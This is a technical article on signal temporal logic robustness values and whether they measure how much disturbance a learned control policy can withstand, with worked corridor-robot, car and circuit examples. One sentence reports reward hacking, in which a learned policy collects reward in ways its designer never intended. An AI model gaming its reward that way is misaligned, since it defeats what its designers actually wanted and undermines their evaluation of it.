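# Signal temporal logic robustness as a safety margin for reinforcement learning policies under disturbances

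## What are temporal-logic specifications, learned policies and safety margins?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities that change over time, such as "always stay at least 0.3 m from the wall" or "stop within three seconds of the brake command". A short program can check whether a recording of a machine's behaviour meets such a requirement. It can also compute a number, called the robustness value, that measures by how much the recording satisfies or violates the requirement. Researchers developed this value around 2010 with analog circuits, conventional control systems and models of biochemical reactions in mind.

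Many controllers now come from reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns a control rule, called a policy, by trial and error, usually in simulation. The policy is typically a neural network, and its designers cannot tell from inspecting it how the machine will behave in a gust of wind or with a heavier load. They would benefit from a safety margin, a number that measures how much disturbance the machine can withstand before it violates its requirement. Whether the robustness value can be that number depends on what specifications, policies and margins are.

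### Runs, predicates and operators

A run, also called a signal or trace, is one recorded trajectory of the system. For a delivery robot in a corridor, a run might consist of its speed and its distance to the nearest wall, measured ten times a second for a minute. Mathematically, a run is a function x that assigns a list of real numbers x(t) to each time t.

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a condition on the values at a single moment. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it in the usual way, using a function h that turns the measurements x into one number. The predicate is true when h(x) ≥ 0 and false when h(x) < 0. If d is the robot's distance from the wall in metres, then h = d − 0.3 expresses "at least 0.3 m from the wall". Some papers write > in place of ≥, which changes the result only when h(x) = 0.

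Operators combine predicates into longer formulas. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and a and b are times in seconds.

| Operator | Symbol | True at time t when | Everyday safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | ¬φ | φ is false at t | The lift door is not open. |
| and | φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t | The car is in its lane and below 50 km/h. |
| or | φ ∨ ψ | at least one of them is true at t | The crossing is empty or the car is standing still. |
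| always | □[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b | For the next 60 s the robot stays 0.3 m from the wall. |
| eventually | ◇[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b | Within 3 s the car comes to a stop. |
| until | φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to that moment | The guard stays closed until the saw blade stops, at most 10 s from now. |

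A run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at time 0. Some authors write G for "always" and F for "eventually". "Until" is the only timing operator needed, because "eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ". "If φ then ψ", written φ → ψ, is short for "not φ, or ψ".

The time bounds count from the moment at which one evaluates the operator, so they travel along the run when operators sit inside each other. Take □[0,60](brake → ◇[0,3] stopped). If the brake command comes at second 20, the robot must be standing still at some moment between seconds 20 and 23. Nothing in the formula keeps it still at second 24. For that one needs another "always" on the inside, and a specification from circuit design has this shape. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, require that a signal x always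 stay below 6 in absolute value and that, whenever a trigger rises, |x| fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

□(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → ◇[0,600] □[0,300] (|x| < 1)))

Suppose the trigger rises at time 1000. The run passes if |x| stays below 1 for 300 time units, starting at some point between 1000 and 1600. After that, the signal may climb again, up to 6, without breaking the rule.

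A formula can refer to moments after a recording ends. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) adopts a common convention in which "always" passes if no violation occurs before the recording stops, and "eventually" fails if the awaited event has not yet occurred. An "always" requirement can therefore pass only because the test stopped too early.

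### Where STL came from, and why true or false was not enough

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977 as a way to describe how programs behave. A program moves from state to state in steps, so the original logic has a "next step" but no clock. Later variants added real time but still worked on true-or-false signals. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds conditions on real numbers, such as x ≥ 0.3. Bartocci and colleagues attribute part of STL's popularity to how simply it combines continuous time with numerical conditions.

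STL was first used for monitoring, which means checking individual runs, mostly simulated ones. This is much easier than proving something about a whole system. Bartocci and colleagues report that the time needed to check a run grows only in proportion to its length. They also report that whether every run of a system satisfies an STL formula is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, which means no algorithm can answer the question in all cases.

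People who monitored cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software, soon found a true-or-false verdict too coarse. Under a speed limit of 50 km/h, cars at 50.1 and 90 km/h both get "false", while cars at 49.9 and 20 km/h both get "true". *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) made this criticism and extended it to deadlines, because a true-or-false verdict cannot distinguish an event that happens slightly late from one that never happens. Such differences hardly matter for a digital circuit, but physical measurements are noisy, simulations have numerical errors, and the constants in a model or requirement are often guesses.

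Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, made the same point with two signals. The requirement was that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals passed, but the second only just reached the required level and failed after a little bounded noise was added. They replaced the pass/fail verdict with a signed number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in size the further the signal is from a change of verdict. In this example, they added the noise to a finished signal, not to a machine whose controller would have reacted to it.

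### Learned policies and the closed loop

A policy is a rule that maps the current state of a system to an action. In the cart-pole task, a standard exercise in which a cart must balance an upright pole, the state consists of four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, the angle and angular speed of the pole) and the action is a horizontal force in newtons. In reinforcement learning the designer does not write the rule. The designer writes a reward, a number that the learner receives after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) states the objective in its standard form:

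J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and E is the average over random runs. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37% of its full weight.

This objective is a poor substitute for a safety requirement. Because J is an average of sums, a policy can break a limit briefly, or in rare runs, and make up the lost reward elsewhere. A designer also cannot directly encode some timing requirements in a reward. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the vehicle must come to a stop in the next 3 seconds". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues,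 2026) describes another problem, reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in ways its designer never intended. It also describes policy networks as hard to interpret and unreliable in situations unlike their training. An STL formula lets the designer judge the policy by a standard separate from the reward used to train it.

Engineers judge the policy and the machine together, as a closed loop, rather than the policy alone. The policy reads the sensors and outputs a command, the machine moves, and the sensors register the new state for the policy to read next. An error at one step changes the state that determines the next action, so the loop may damp a small push within a second or amplify it into a crash.

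Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. In STL the requirement is □(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂), where y is the sideways position, v the speed, and C₁ and C₂ are fixed limits. The learned controller met this requirement under the simulator's default settings. When the researchers changed two factors that scale the effect of the steering and speed commands, the same controller drove erratically and the car crossed a boundary.

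### Four kinds of disturbance

The default settings in that example are the nominal system, the one the designers assumed. Reality can depart from it in four ways.

External forces, such as wind on a quadrotor, act on the machine. Sensor error gives the policy a wrong state, such as a pole angle that is off by 0.05 radians. With actuator error, the motors carry out a different command from the one the policy computed, or carry out the right command too late. Physical parameters such as mass or friction may also differ from their values in the simulator. These kinds of disturbance overlap, so a modeller has some choice in how to represent them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, represented actuator error as changes in parameters, namely the two scaling factors.

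Kinds of disturbance differ in their units and in where they enter the control loop, and a policy can cope with one but not another. In an early experiment, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, 2022) trained four algorithms on the cart-pole task without disturbances, then added disturbances of five shapes to the forces on the pole, the actions or the observations. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, performed almost ideally under a sudden, lasting error of up to 5 N in its action. A brief spike in the observations, even a very large one, did little harm to any of the four algorithms, but a repeating sawtooth error in the observations quickly reduced the performance of all four to near zero. The two algorithms built for robustness did about as well as the two that were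 not. Performance was measured by average reward, so the experiment shows when control broke down but not when a particular safety limit was violated.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger benchmark, has more than sixty tasks in which disturbances can enter through the observations, the actions or the environment. Both standard and robust algorithms often fell short on the harder tasks, even when the disturbance entered at only one of these points. Saying that a policy "tolerates disturbances" therefore means little without specifying the kind of disturbance, where it enters and its shape.

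### A set of disturbances or a distribution over them

It must also name a disturbance model, which is the assumption about which disturbances can occur. One option is a bounded set. For example, the sideways wind never exceeds 5 m/s in either direction but can vary in any way within that range, including the worst possible sequence of gusts. The other option is a probability distribution, such as a bell curve for the wind centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 m/s.

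With a set of disturbances, one can hope to show that every run meets the requirement, whereas a distribution usually supports only the claim that a run meets it with some probability. That claim can hold even if the policy always fails in one particular, unlikely wind. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) describes a way to turn a distribution into a set by keeping only the parameter values whose probability density exceeds a chosen threshold. The set always leaves some values out. Under the bell curve just described, about one gust in eighty is stronger than 5 m/s, and a guarantee for the set does not cover those gusts. A wider set leaves out less, but then the designer must prepare for worst cases that may almost never occur.

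### What engineers ask of a margin

Control engineers used safety margins long before neural networks were trained to control vehicles. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, describe the classical margins as "safety factors" for the mismatch between the model used in design and the real system. These margins measure how much mismatch is possible before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of dying out. The gain margin is the factor by which the real system's response can exceed or fall short of the model's before the feedback loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, expressed as an angle within one cycle of oscillation.

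In one worked example, the loop stays stable until the gain reaches 3.6 times its nominal value (about 11 decibels) or the phase lag reaches 29.1°, which at the relevant frequency corresponds to a delay of roughly 0.29 seconds. The loop would therefore stay stable if the motor were twice as strong as its data sheet says, but not if the onboard computer took 0.4 seconds to respond. Typical requirements are to tolerate a doubling or halving of the gain (6 decibels in either direction) and 45° of phase lag. This design meets the gain requirement but not the phase requirement.

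A margin is the amount of change the system can take, measured in the units of that change, and it lets engineers compare designs. Lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara recommend a classical stability test because it measures relative stability "rather than merely a yes or no answer". Fainekos and Pappas replaced a yes-or-no verdict with a number for a similar reason.

Even classical margins can overstate how robust a loop is. Seiler and colleagues give a second loop with a phase margin of 45° and an upper gain limit of 2.1, which meets both typical requirements, yet a small simultaneous change in gain and phase makes it unstable. They warn that automated design may improve both margins while making the loop less robust to such combined changes. Reinforcement learning automates design over a very large class of controllers, so this warning is quite relevant to it.

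The robustness value differs from these margins in its units. For the robot in the corridor, it is measured in metres of distance from the wall, while the disturbances are measured in newtons, radians or kilograms. Can engineers still use it to estimate how much disturbance a learned policy will withstand, as they use gain and phase margins for a classical loop? And would any such estimate still be valid when the policy is a network that nobody can interpret and the disturbance model is itself partly a guess?

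## How is the robustness of a run computed, and what does it guarantee?

The robustness value approximates a distance between runs, so its definition starts with a way to measure how far apart two runs are. Fainekos and Pappas compare the runs moment by moment and keep the largest gap:

dist(x, y) = supₜ |x(t) − y(t)|

The supremum, written sup, is the maximum when one exists. If two robots drive down a corridor 0.05 m apart for a minute, except for one instant when they are 0.4 m apart, the distance between their runs is 0.4 m. When a state has several components, |·| can be any agreed distance, such as the straight-line distance.

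### The robustness degree

A formula φ splits the set of all runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The robustness degree of a run is its distance from the opposite group, with a plus sign if the run satisfies φ and a minus sign if it violates φ:

- If x satisfies φ, degree(φ, x) = + inf { dist(x, y) : y violates φ }.
- If x violates φ, degree(φ, x) = − inf { dist(x, y) : y satisfies φ }.

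The infimum, written inf, is the minimum when one exists. One can picture the size of the degree as the radius of the widest tube around the run in which every other run has the same truth value. Here "all runs" means all functions of time, including those that no machine could produce, such as a run in which the robot jumps half a metre in a millisecond. The nearest violating run may be one of these, in which case the degree understates how safe the machine's possible runs are.

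Fainekos and Pappas give an example with two readings. The reading must stay between 1 and 2 until it is at least 0 but less than 1. The run (1, 0.5) satisfies this requirement with a robustness degree of 0.5, because the second reading would have to rise to 1 or fall below 0 to violate it. The run (1.7, 1.3) violates the requirement with a degree of −0.3, because the second reading would have to drop by 0.3 to reach the edge of the target range.

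They found these numbers by listing every combination of true and false predicates at every step, keeping the combinations that satisfy the formula, and translating them back into sets of readings. With two predicates there are four combinations per step, so two steps give 16. A one-minute recording with ten readings a second has 600 steps, which give 4⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 362 digits. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also note that the degree is generally hard to calculate because the set of violating runs is hard to calculate. In practice, people therefore compute a different number.

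### The recursive robustness value

To compute the robustness value ρ(φ, x, t), one scores each predicate at each moment, then combines the scores with minima and maxima, following the structure of the formula φ.

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate | signed distance from x(t) to the edge of the region where the predicate is true (positive inside, negative outside) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, x, t) |
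| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, x, t) and ρ(ψ, x, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, x, t) and ρ(ψ, x, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, x, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, x, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, x, t′) and the lowest value of φ from t until just before t′ |

The robustness of the whole run, written ρ(φ, x), is its value at time 0. For each moment t′ at which ψ might take over from the first condition, the rule for "until" takes the lower of two values: ψ's value at t′ and the first condition's lowest value up to t′. The result is the highest of these minimums over all t′. Donzé and Maler observe that only the rule for predicates is new. If a predicate scores +1 when true and −1 when false, the remaining rules reproduce the ordinary true-or-false meaning of the formula.

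Papers use different names for this number. Fainekos and Pappas call it the robustness estimate, Donzé and Maler call it space robustness, and Lindemann and colleagues call it robust semantics. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) calls it the spatial robustness degree, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) calls it the robustness degree. A reader who sees "robustness degree" in a paper should check whether it means the exact distance or the recursive value, because the two can differ.

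### A worked example

Suppose a robot measures its distance d from the wall at four steps and gets 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 m. It has two requirements:

- φ₁ = □[0,3] (d ≥ 0.3). The robot always stays at least 0.3 m from the wall.
- φ₂ = □[0,2] (d ≥ 0.6 ∨ ◇[0,1] (d ≥ 0.8)). At steps 0 to 2, the distance is at least 0.6 m, or it reaches 0.8 m by the next step.

On a line, the signed distance for "d ≥ c" is just d − c. The time bounds count steps.

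| Step | d | d − 0.3 | d − 0.6 | Larger of d − 0.8 now and at the next step | Value of the "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | | | |

The value of φ₁ is the minimum of the third column, 0.2 m, and the value of φ₂ is the minimum of the last column, 0.1 m. The value of φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is the smaller of the two, 0.1 m.

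This 0.1 comes only from comparing the last reading, 0.9 m, with the threshold of 0.8 m. It would be the same if the first reading were 12 m instead of 1.2 m. Lindemann and colleagues give a larger example, in which a delivery robot must visit region A and then region B on time while avoiding regions C and D. A route that cuts through D scores −0.15, one that barely misses D scores 0.01, and four other distinct routes all score 0.25. Because minima and maxima discard everything except the critical moment, researchers have also proposed averaged and smoothed variants of the value, mostly for optimisation.

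"If φ then ψ" is short for "not φ, or ψ", so its value is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). For example, under the rule "if the driver brakes, the car stops within 3 s", a run in which the driver never touches the pedal can score well because the pedal stays far from the braking threshold. That score gives no information about whether the car can stop.

### The guarantee

Theorem 13 of Fainekos and Pappas places the value between zero and the degree. For a run that satisfies the formula, 0 ≤ ρ ≤ degree. For a run that violates it, degree ≤ ρ ≤ 0. In both cases

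|ρ(φ, x)| ≤ |degree(φ, x)|

By their Corollary 14, if ρ(φ, x) = ε ≠ 0, then φ has the same truth value on x and on every run y with dist(x, y) < |ε|.

In the worked example, ε is 0.1 m. Lowering every reading by 0.09 m gives 1.11, 0.71, 0.41 and 0.81 m, which still meets both requirements. Lowering only the last reading by 0.11 m, to 0.79 m, breaks φ₂, because the robot is closer than 0.6 m at step 2 and does not get back to 0.8 m by step 3. So the value and the degree are both exactly 0.1 m here.

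*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) contains a related and somewhat more informative result. When predicates use signed distances, the value never changes by more than the run does:

|ρ(φ, x) − ρ(φ, y)| ≤ dist(x, y)

The robustness value is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1. If the robot's range sensor is accurate to 0.03 m and the recorded run scores 0.1 m, the true run scores between 0.07 and 0.13 m. The tester then knows that the verdict is correct and that at least 0.07 m of margin remains after sensor error.

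The guarantee also covers mistakes in the requirement's thresholds, as Donzé and Maler note, because raising a threshold by 0.05 m has the same effect on a score as lowering the reading by 0.05 m. The designer of the corridor robot could raise all three thresholds (0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 m) by less than 0.1 m, and the run would still pass.

A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether the run satisfies the formula, because the critical reading then lies on the edge of a region, and the signed distance is zero whether or not the region includes its edge. Fainekos and Pappas therefore prove only that a positive value implies the formula is true and a negative value implies it is false.

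The robustness guarantee applies to changes to a finished run. The definition of ρ does not include the closed-loop dynamics, which determine how far a gust of wind moves the run.

### Where the value falls short of the degree

The value can be much smaller than the degree, nearly always because the formula contains "or" or a related operator. A change to the run violates "φ and ψ" if it violates either part, so the distance to the nearest violation is the smaller of the two parts' distances, which the minimum gives exactly. A change violates "φ or ψ" only if it violates both parts. It must be at least as large as the larger of the two distances, but it may need to be larger still, because the smallest change that violates φ may leave ψ satisfied.

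In Example 17 of Fainekos and Pappas, the signal stays at 0 and the formula is "always p₁ or p₂", where p₁ is true between −1 and 2 and p₂ is true between −2 and 1. These intervals could be the ranges, in meters along a track, of two antennas, with a robot that must stay in contact with at least one of them. At position 0, the robot is 1 m from the nearest edge of each range, so each predicate scores 1 and the computed value is 1. But if the robot moves 1 m to the right and leaves the second antenna's range, it is still in range of the first. It loses contact only after moving 2 m in either direction, so the robustness degree is 2.

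Their Example 18 is more extreme. The signal again stays at 0, and the formula is "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)". Every number meets this condition, so no run can violate it and the degree is infinite. But 0 lies on the edge of both regions, so both predicates score 0 and the value is 0.

"Until" and "eventually" can cause the same problem, because their rules contain a maximum. The run (1, 0.5) from the earlier two-reading case has a degree of 0.5, but its computed value is 0. The first reading lies on the border between the two regions, so it scores 0 for both. A small move in either direction would not violate the requirement, since the reading would land in one region or the other.

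This error is safe for a run that satisfies its formula, because the tube around the run is at least as wide as the value indicates. But the value can understate how badly a run violates its formula. A score of −0.1 guarantees that no run within 0.1 of this one satisfies the formula, but the nearest run that does could be much further away.

If a formula uses only predicates, "and" and "always", and the run satisfies it, the value equals the degree (Fainekos and Pappas, Proposition 19). Many safety rules have this form because they require conditions to hold at all times, such as keeping 0.3 m from the wall, staying in the lane below the speed limit, or holding a pole within 12° of vertical. The value also equals the degree when a run violates a formula that uses only predicates, "or" and "eventually" (Corollary 20). A response rule such as "after every brake command, the car stops within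 3 s" belongs to neither group, so its value may be too small.

The proposition's condition is sufficient for equality but not necessary. φ₂ in the worked example contains both "or" and "eventually", yet its value is exact because the smallest change that breaks it affects only the last reading. A designer can sometimes also remove the gap by rewriting the formula. Merging the two antenna ranges in Example 17 into a single predicate, "position between −2 and 2", raises the value from 1 to 2 without changing the requirement.

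### The same rule, a different score

How a predicate is written can change the robustness value even more. Fainekos and Pappas score a predicate by signed distance. Donzé and Maler, whose definition later papers often follow, score it by the value of its function h. A designer can write "at least 0.3 m from the wall" as d − 0.3 ≥ 0 or as d² − 0.09 ≥ 0, which are equivalent for positive d. Under Donzé and Maler's definition, the four distances in the example give a score of 0.2 m for the first version and 0.5² − 0.09 = 0.16 m² for the second. Multiplying d − 0.3 by 100 raises the score to 20 for the same run.

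Reading some of these scores as distances can dangerously overstate the safety margin. Since d² − 0.09 = (d − 0.3)(d + 0.3), the squared version gives a larger score than d − 0.3 whenever d exceeds 0.7 m. A robot that stays 1.2 m from the wall scores 1.35, but a shift of just over 0.9 m towards the wall breaks the rule. Corollary 14 does not apply to such a score.

Donzé and Maler's guarantee is correct because it applies to the outputs of the predicate functions, which they call secondary signals. They state in Theorem 1 that the truth value stays the same as long as every secondary signal changes by less than ρ. For the squared version, this limits how much d² can change, and that limit has to be converted into metres.

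Sometimes it is easy to convert a predicate's function value to a signed distance. One of Donzé and Maler's examples is the predicate x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0, whose function equals 1 at the point (1, 1). Dividing this value by the length of the coefficient vector, √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, gives a signed distance of about 0.45. A move of this length from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.6) reaches the boundary. Fainekos and Pappas point out that efficient optimisation methods can find the distance to a convex region from a point outside it.

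For other functions, it is enough to have a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that h never changes by more than L times the change in the state. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove that if every predicate function has such a constant, so does the robustness value of the whole formula. For φ ∧ ψ, it is the larger of the constants for φ and ψ. Dividing the robustness value by the formula's constant gives a radius, in the units of the state, within which the truth value cannot change.

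This radius can be conservative. If the corridor is 2 m wide, d² changes at most 4 times as fast as d, so L = 4. The squared version then guarantees only 0.16 / 4 = 0.04 m, one fifth of the true margin of 0.2 m. Without an upper limit on d, d² has no Lipschitz constant.

Readers can interpret a published robustness value only if they know the predicate functions used to compute it. Two research groups could test policies on the same task with the same safety rule and publish scores that are not comparable because their predicate functions differ.

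### Metres and metres per second

When a formula combines different physical quantities, the choice of units can change which requirement has the smallest margin, even if the margins are signed distances. Suppose the robot must stay 0.3 m from the wall and below 1.5 m/s. In one run it comes within 0.5 m of the wall and reaches 1.4 m/s. The margins are 0.2 m and 0.1 m/s, so the minimum is 0.1 and comes from the speed. If the engineer records speed in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin becomes 0.36 km/h, so the minimum is 0.2 and comes from the wall.

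*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends robustness values to a more expressive logic and finds the same limitation. The paper says that a value that mixes units has no direct physical interpretation, and it traces the problem to the standard definition of STL robustness. It suggests making every quantity dimensionless by dividing it by its known operating range.

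*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) shows why this matters with a robot whose position, on a scale from 0 to 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the position margin is 1, and the value of the conjunction is 1 for every whole battery level from 31 to 100, so a robot with a barely sufficient battery gets the same value as one with a full battery. Dividing each margin by the range of its quantity reduces the position margin to 0.1 and gives a battery level of 31 a margin of 0.01. The battery then determines the value whenever its level is below 40.

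The geometric guarantee still holds after normalisation if we also normalise the distance between runs. Let sᵢ be the scale for the i-th quantity, and define the distance between two states as the largest |xᵢ − yᵢ| / sᵢ. With scales of 2 m for distance and 2 m/s for speed, the run above has normalised margins of 0.1 and 0.05, so its robustness is 0.05. Any run that stays within 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s of it at all times also passes.

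But the designer chooses the scales, which determine how many metres count as much as one metre per second. In a 10 m hall, a designer might use s = 10 m for distance. The wall margin would then be 0.02 and would become the critical one. For a safety margin, dividing by the largest expected deviation seems more sensible than dividing by the operating range. With expected deviations of 0.05 m and 0.1 m/s, the margins are 4 and 1. A value above 1 would mean that the run stays safe under every expected deviation, and this run falls just short. This method requires knowing what deviations to expect.

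Some kinds of rescaling do not address the problem. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) considers the predicates x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 for signals that mostly stay between −3 and 3. Both are practically always false, but their values differ by a factor of about a million. The paper applies the function tanh to every predicate's value, which compresses it into the range from −1 to 1. This limits the effect of outliers, which helps a learning algorithm. However, tanh preserves order and treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, so the new value of the whole formula, with all its minimums, maximums and minus signs, is tanh of the old one. If the speed predicate was critical before, it still is, and only separate scales for separate quantities can change that.

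### What happens between the samples

A computer records a run as a list of samples, which can miss what the robot does between them. The robot could touch the wall and bounce back between two readings of 0.5 m. Chalupa and colleagues let the user choose how to interpolate between samples. Donzé and Maler connect them with straight lines, which is convenient but hides any such dip in distance, because a straight line between two readings never goes below the lower one.

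Fainekos and Pappas instead use a limit, E(Δ), on how much the signal can change in a time Δ. By their Theorem 49, if the sampling step is a constant Δ, the value of the continuous run differs from the sampled value by at most E(Δ). The theorem requires the sampling times to line up with the time bounds in the formula and the recording to be long enough, and it uses a slightly stricter version of "until".

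In one of their examples, the output of a feedback system with a saturating actuator must enter the band from −0.25 to 0.25 between seconds 6 and 8 and then stay there for 10 seconds. With a step of 0.01 s, the sampled robustness is 0.2379 and E is about 0.0485, which puts the continuous robustness between 0.1894 and 0.2864, although it cannot exceed 0.25 because no point in the band is further than that from its edge. In another example, a noisy signal sampled every 0.5 s can change by up to 1.7 between samples. Its sampled robustness of about 1.737 is just large enough to prove that the continuous signal meets its requirement, and a more robust run could be sampled more coarsely.

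Suppose the corridor robot took its four readings one second apart and never moves faster than 0.5 m/s. Then E = 0.5 m, so the sampled value of 0.2 m for φ₁ is too small to prove that the robot satisfied φ₁ between readings. The individual readings give a tighter bound. If the distance goes from 0.8 m to 0.5 m in one second, the robot can come no closer than 0.4 m at that speed, and the other intervals allow no closer approach. The robot therefore stayed at least 0.3 m away, with at least 0.1 m to spare. Ten readings a second would reduce E to 0.05 m and make this interval-by-interval check unnecessary.

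Sparse sampling can also make a robustness score infinite, because the minimum over an empty set is +∞ by convention. Fainekos and Pappas describe a recording that is sampled every 0.5 s and ends at 2.4 s, with a requirement that a condition always hold from 2.2 to 4.2 s. No sample falls in this window, so the formula counts as true with infinite robustness. To rule out such cases, they require the sampling step to be shorter than a third of the formula's shortest time window and the recording to cover all the windows. Anyone who scores thousands of simulated runs automatically should check both conditions.

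### Robustness in time

Every guarantee so far concerns changes in a signal's value at a given moment, and robustness does not measure how much delay a run can tolerate. Take the requirement ◇[0,3] (v ≤ 0.5), meaning that a car must slow to 0.5 m/s or less within 3 s. Two cars start at 3 m/s. Car A brakes at 1 m/s² and stops after 3 s, while car B brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 1 s. Both reach zero speed within the window, so both have a robustness value of 0.5 m/s. If the brakes respond 0.6 s late, car A is still moving at 0.6 m/s at the deadline and fails, while car B stops well before the deadline and passes.

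Donzé and Maler introduced time robustness to capture this difference. For a predicate at time t, the left time robustness is how long the predicate has already had its current truth value, and the right time robustness is how long it will keep it. Both count as positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The usual minima and maxima then combine these signed durations into a time robustness for the whole formula. If the left time robustness has magnitude s, the formula's truth value stays the same when all events happen later by less than s. The right time robustness gives the same guarantee for events that happen earlier.

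Car A has been at or below 0.5 m/s for 0.5 s when the window closes, so its left time robustness is 0.5 s. Car B's is about 2.2 s. These times cannot be determined from the ordinary robustness value. Delaying car B's run by one second changes its speed by up to 3 m/s at some moments, far more than the 0.5 m/s that the value covers, but the car still meets the requirement.

The left and right values each apply only when all events shift in the same direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) also considers shifts in which one predicate changes early and another late. This could happen if, for example, one sensor is slow and another's clock runs ahead.

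Time robustness and the ordinary value have different units, and neither determines the other. Donzé and Maler trade one off against the other for a given run by requiring each predicate to hold with a margin of at least c, then computing the time robustness of this stricter formula. For car A, c = 0 gives the 0.5 s computed earlier. With c = 0.3 m/s, the car must slow to 0.2 m/s, which it does at 2.8 s, so it can tolerate a delay of only 0.2 s. With c = 0.5 m/s, it must stop completely and can tolerate no delay.

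## Does high robustness mean that a policy tolerates large disturbances?

If the corridor robot's run has a robustness of 0.1 m, every run within 0.1 m of it also meets the requirements. But a gust of wind acts on the closed loop, so how far it pushes the robot from that run depends on how the policy responds. One policy may cancel a strong gust before the robot has moved a centimetre, while another may swerve in a light gust. Without wind, both could drive the same run and get the same robustness value.

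A policy's disturbance tolerance is the largest disturbance under which every run still meets the specification. It depends on the robustness of the undisturbed run and on how strongly the closed loop amplifies or damps a disturbance. Researchers disagree about how much one can infer about tolerance from robustness alone.

### Two readings of the robustness value

Lindemann and colleagues define a measure of risk from the robustness degree and interpret it "in terms of the size of permissible disturbances". Similarly, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) write in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that runs with high robustness are much less likely to fail when noise or perturbations affect the system. If "disturbance" means a change added to the finished run, Lindemann and colleagues' interpretation follows directly from the robustness degree's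 guarantee.

Lindemann and colleagues give an example with a different kind of disturbance. A capacitor starts at 5 V and discharges through a resistor of uncertain resistance. Its voltage must not exceed 1 V from second 2 onwards. The robustness degree is 0.38 V or more in at least 90% of cases, which they say helps to quantify how much uncertainty the circuit can handle, such as uncertainty about its starting voltage.

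A circuit with a robustness of exactly 0.38 V has a resistance of about 0.96 ohms, and its voltage falls to 0.62 V at second 2. By then 12.4% of the starting voltage remains, so the circuit would still pass if it started at 8.06 V. It therefore tolerates an error of about 3.06 V in the starting voltage, eight times its robustness. If the resistance is uncertain instead, the circuit passes up to about 1.24 ohms, an increase of 0.28 ohms. Calculating either tolerance from the robustness requires the equation for the discharge.

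Robustness underestimates the disturbance this circuit can tolerate, because the circuit damps errors in its starting voltage. In other cases, robustness can greatly overestimate the tolerable disturbance. Akella and Ames (2021), in *Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction*, steer a point across a square so that it comes within 0.1 of a target in 2 seconds. The undisturbed run has a robustness of 0.09, close to the maximum of 0.1, but the same controller misses the target when there is a disturbance. Akella and Ames conclude that the controller "is not as robust as once claimed".

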